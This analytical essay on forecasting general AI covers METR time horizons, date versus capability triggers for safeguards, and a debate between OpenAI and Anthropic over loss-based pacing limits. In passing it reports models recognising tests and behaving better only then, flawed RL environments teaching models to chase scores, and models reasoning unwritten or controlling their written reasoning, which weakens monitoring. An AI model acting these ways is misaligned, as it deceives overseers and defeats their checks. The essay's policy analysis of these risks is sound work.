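RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reports that forecasters of general AI lack resolved forecasts to calibrate against, benchmarks that resist saturation and gaming, continuous insight into what AI models can do, and independent checks of the most influential forecasting models. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The review also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree sharply about when general AI will arrive. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it, so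 its figures are worth checking against their original sources.

RAND treats the shift towards earlier dates in expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as a stronger signal because it considers the methods independent. They are probably less independent than RAND suggests. Many forecasters follow the same charts, including METR's, so one misleading chart could shift the forecasts from several methods at once.

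The review recommends using forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners choose situations that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and work out a response to each without first agreeing on how likely an attack is. RAND also wants forecasters to ask conditional questions, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a given decision would change that chance. By this standard, the table above would be more useful if it showed how an electricity shortage or an agreement between developers would change the weights.

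The scenarios for 2030 in the *International AI Safety Report* range from a plateau to rapid acceleration. Bengio and colleagues write that shortages of data or energy could cause a plateau, and that AI that speeds up AI research could cause rapid acceleration. These possible causes are close to the assumptions behind the slow and fast cases in the table. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

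Such evidence also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, the Safety Report said that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. Three months later, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. The two figures may not define reliability in the same way, but the difference supports RAND's warning that annual assessments would be too slow if progress is fast.

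### Planning by date or by capability

A government can tie a rule to a date or to a measured level of capability. Suppose it wants a safeguard in place before models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success, and the safeguard takes a year to build. It could require the safeguard by 1 January 2028, or it could start building when a model reaches a 40-hour horizon, a working week.

| Doubling time | Safeguard due on 1 January 2028 | Safeguard begun at a 40-hour horizon | Horizon at which work must begin to finish in time |
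|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months late | 6 months late | 10 hours |
| 131 days | 5 months late | 3 months late | 24 hours |
| 196 days | 2 months early | 1 month early | 46 hours |

The rule tied to capability misses by less because it depends on a forecast of only two doublings instead of 3.4, but the last column shows that getting the rate wrong still matters. To be safe at the fastest rate, the government would have had to begin when models reached ten hours. That point has already passed, since METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026.

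RAND suggests triggers of this kind for reviewing plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks without help, or doing more than half of AI research. If "several weeks" means at least 80 hours of work, the first trigger is only about one doubling short of a working month, which gives 94 to 208 days' notice. That is enough time to review a policy, but probably not to build a new institution.

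Unlike date-based rules, capability rules also need a measurement that keeps working. In May, METR's measurements were reliable only up to 16 hours, so an official with a 40-hour trigger would have had no dependable reading until at least November, when Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks. Developers also often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

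A sensible plan can use both fixed dates and measurements of capability. Slow, inexpensive preparations, such as training inspectors, can begin on a fixed date, since little is lost if the capability arrives late. Expensive restrictions can wait for a measurement, but take effect on a backstop date if the measurement fails or a company withholds it.

### Loss as a limit on development

Some AI developers and researchers want to use such measurements to control the pace of AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a particular country, or worldwide, build AI systems above a specified level of capability. The paper responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed for pacing. A pacing agreement has to specify how to measure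 capability.

In an OpenAI essay in November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss "and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He wants each limit to come with a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He also wants shared rules for testing models with a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 before anyone uses them, partly because he expects such models to be better at recognising when they are being tested. According to PYMNTS, he did not propose a first limit or a date.

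Loss would give more warning than a benchmark does. Small runs predict loss, so a developer could know before paying for a large run that it would cross a limit on loss. Loss also reflects better methods, which the limits on training compute in current laws do not. thezvi quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural measure to build limits around.

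Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December. He shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight and calls the publication of OpenAI's figures a valuable contribution, but he raises three objections to using loss as a limit.

His best-supported objection is that loss does not reflect the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. This is a decisive argument against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had also asked for other measurements, so the two men disagree less than their exchange might suggest.

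Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the limit. IT之家 reports that he cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers normally want the lowest possible loss, but under a limit they would gain from reporting a higher one. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks they could do this with almost no sacrifice, because some training choices raise loss without weakening the model. Outside inspectors with access to the training process could make this harder, though they would need to know which changes had a legitimate purpose.

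The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more RL. Kaplan considers RL riskier because a flawed scoring procedure can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the task. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, simulated settings where models practise. According to 凤凰网, the company has evidence that defective environments contributed to some recent incidents.

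Kaplan adds some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. On an automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, IT之家 reports scores of 3.19 for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. These are four models from one company, and they may differ in more than size. Kaplan warns that newer models are better at noticing when they are being tested, so some of the improvement may reflect better behaviour only during tests.

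In place of a single limit on loss, Kaplan proposes several measures together:

- capability benchmarks such as the ECI, which developers run after all training has finished
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors who work inside the company
- a delay before a company uses a new frontier model internally to develop the next one

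This set covers RL, which loss does not measure, but most of it describes a model that already exists. The delay partly makes up for this, because a rule can fix its length in advance whatever the pace of progress. Loss is the only measure in either proposal that a developer can forecast from small runs, so an agreement could use it as an early warning and base the decision on benchmarks of the finished model.

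Kaplan's evidence also supports one of Pachocki's reasons for watching pretraining. According to IT之家, Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and he notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. Written reasoning is therefore becoming less reliable evidence of what models do. Kaplan still expects monitoring to catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if developers strengthen the monitoring models along with the models they monitor.

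An agreement of either kind would change the forecasts. If developers held at a limit for a year, every date in the table after the start of the hold could move back by up to a year. It would be premature to build that into a forecast now, because no company has agreed to a specific limit on loss, and thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".
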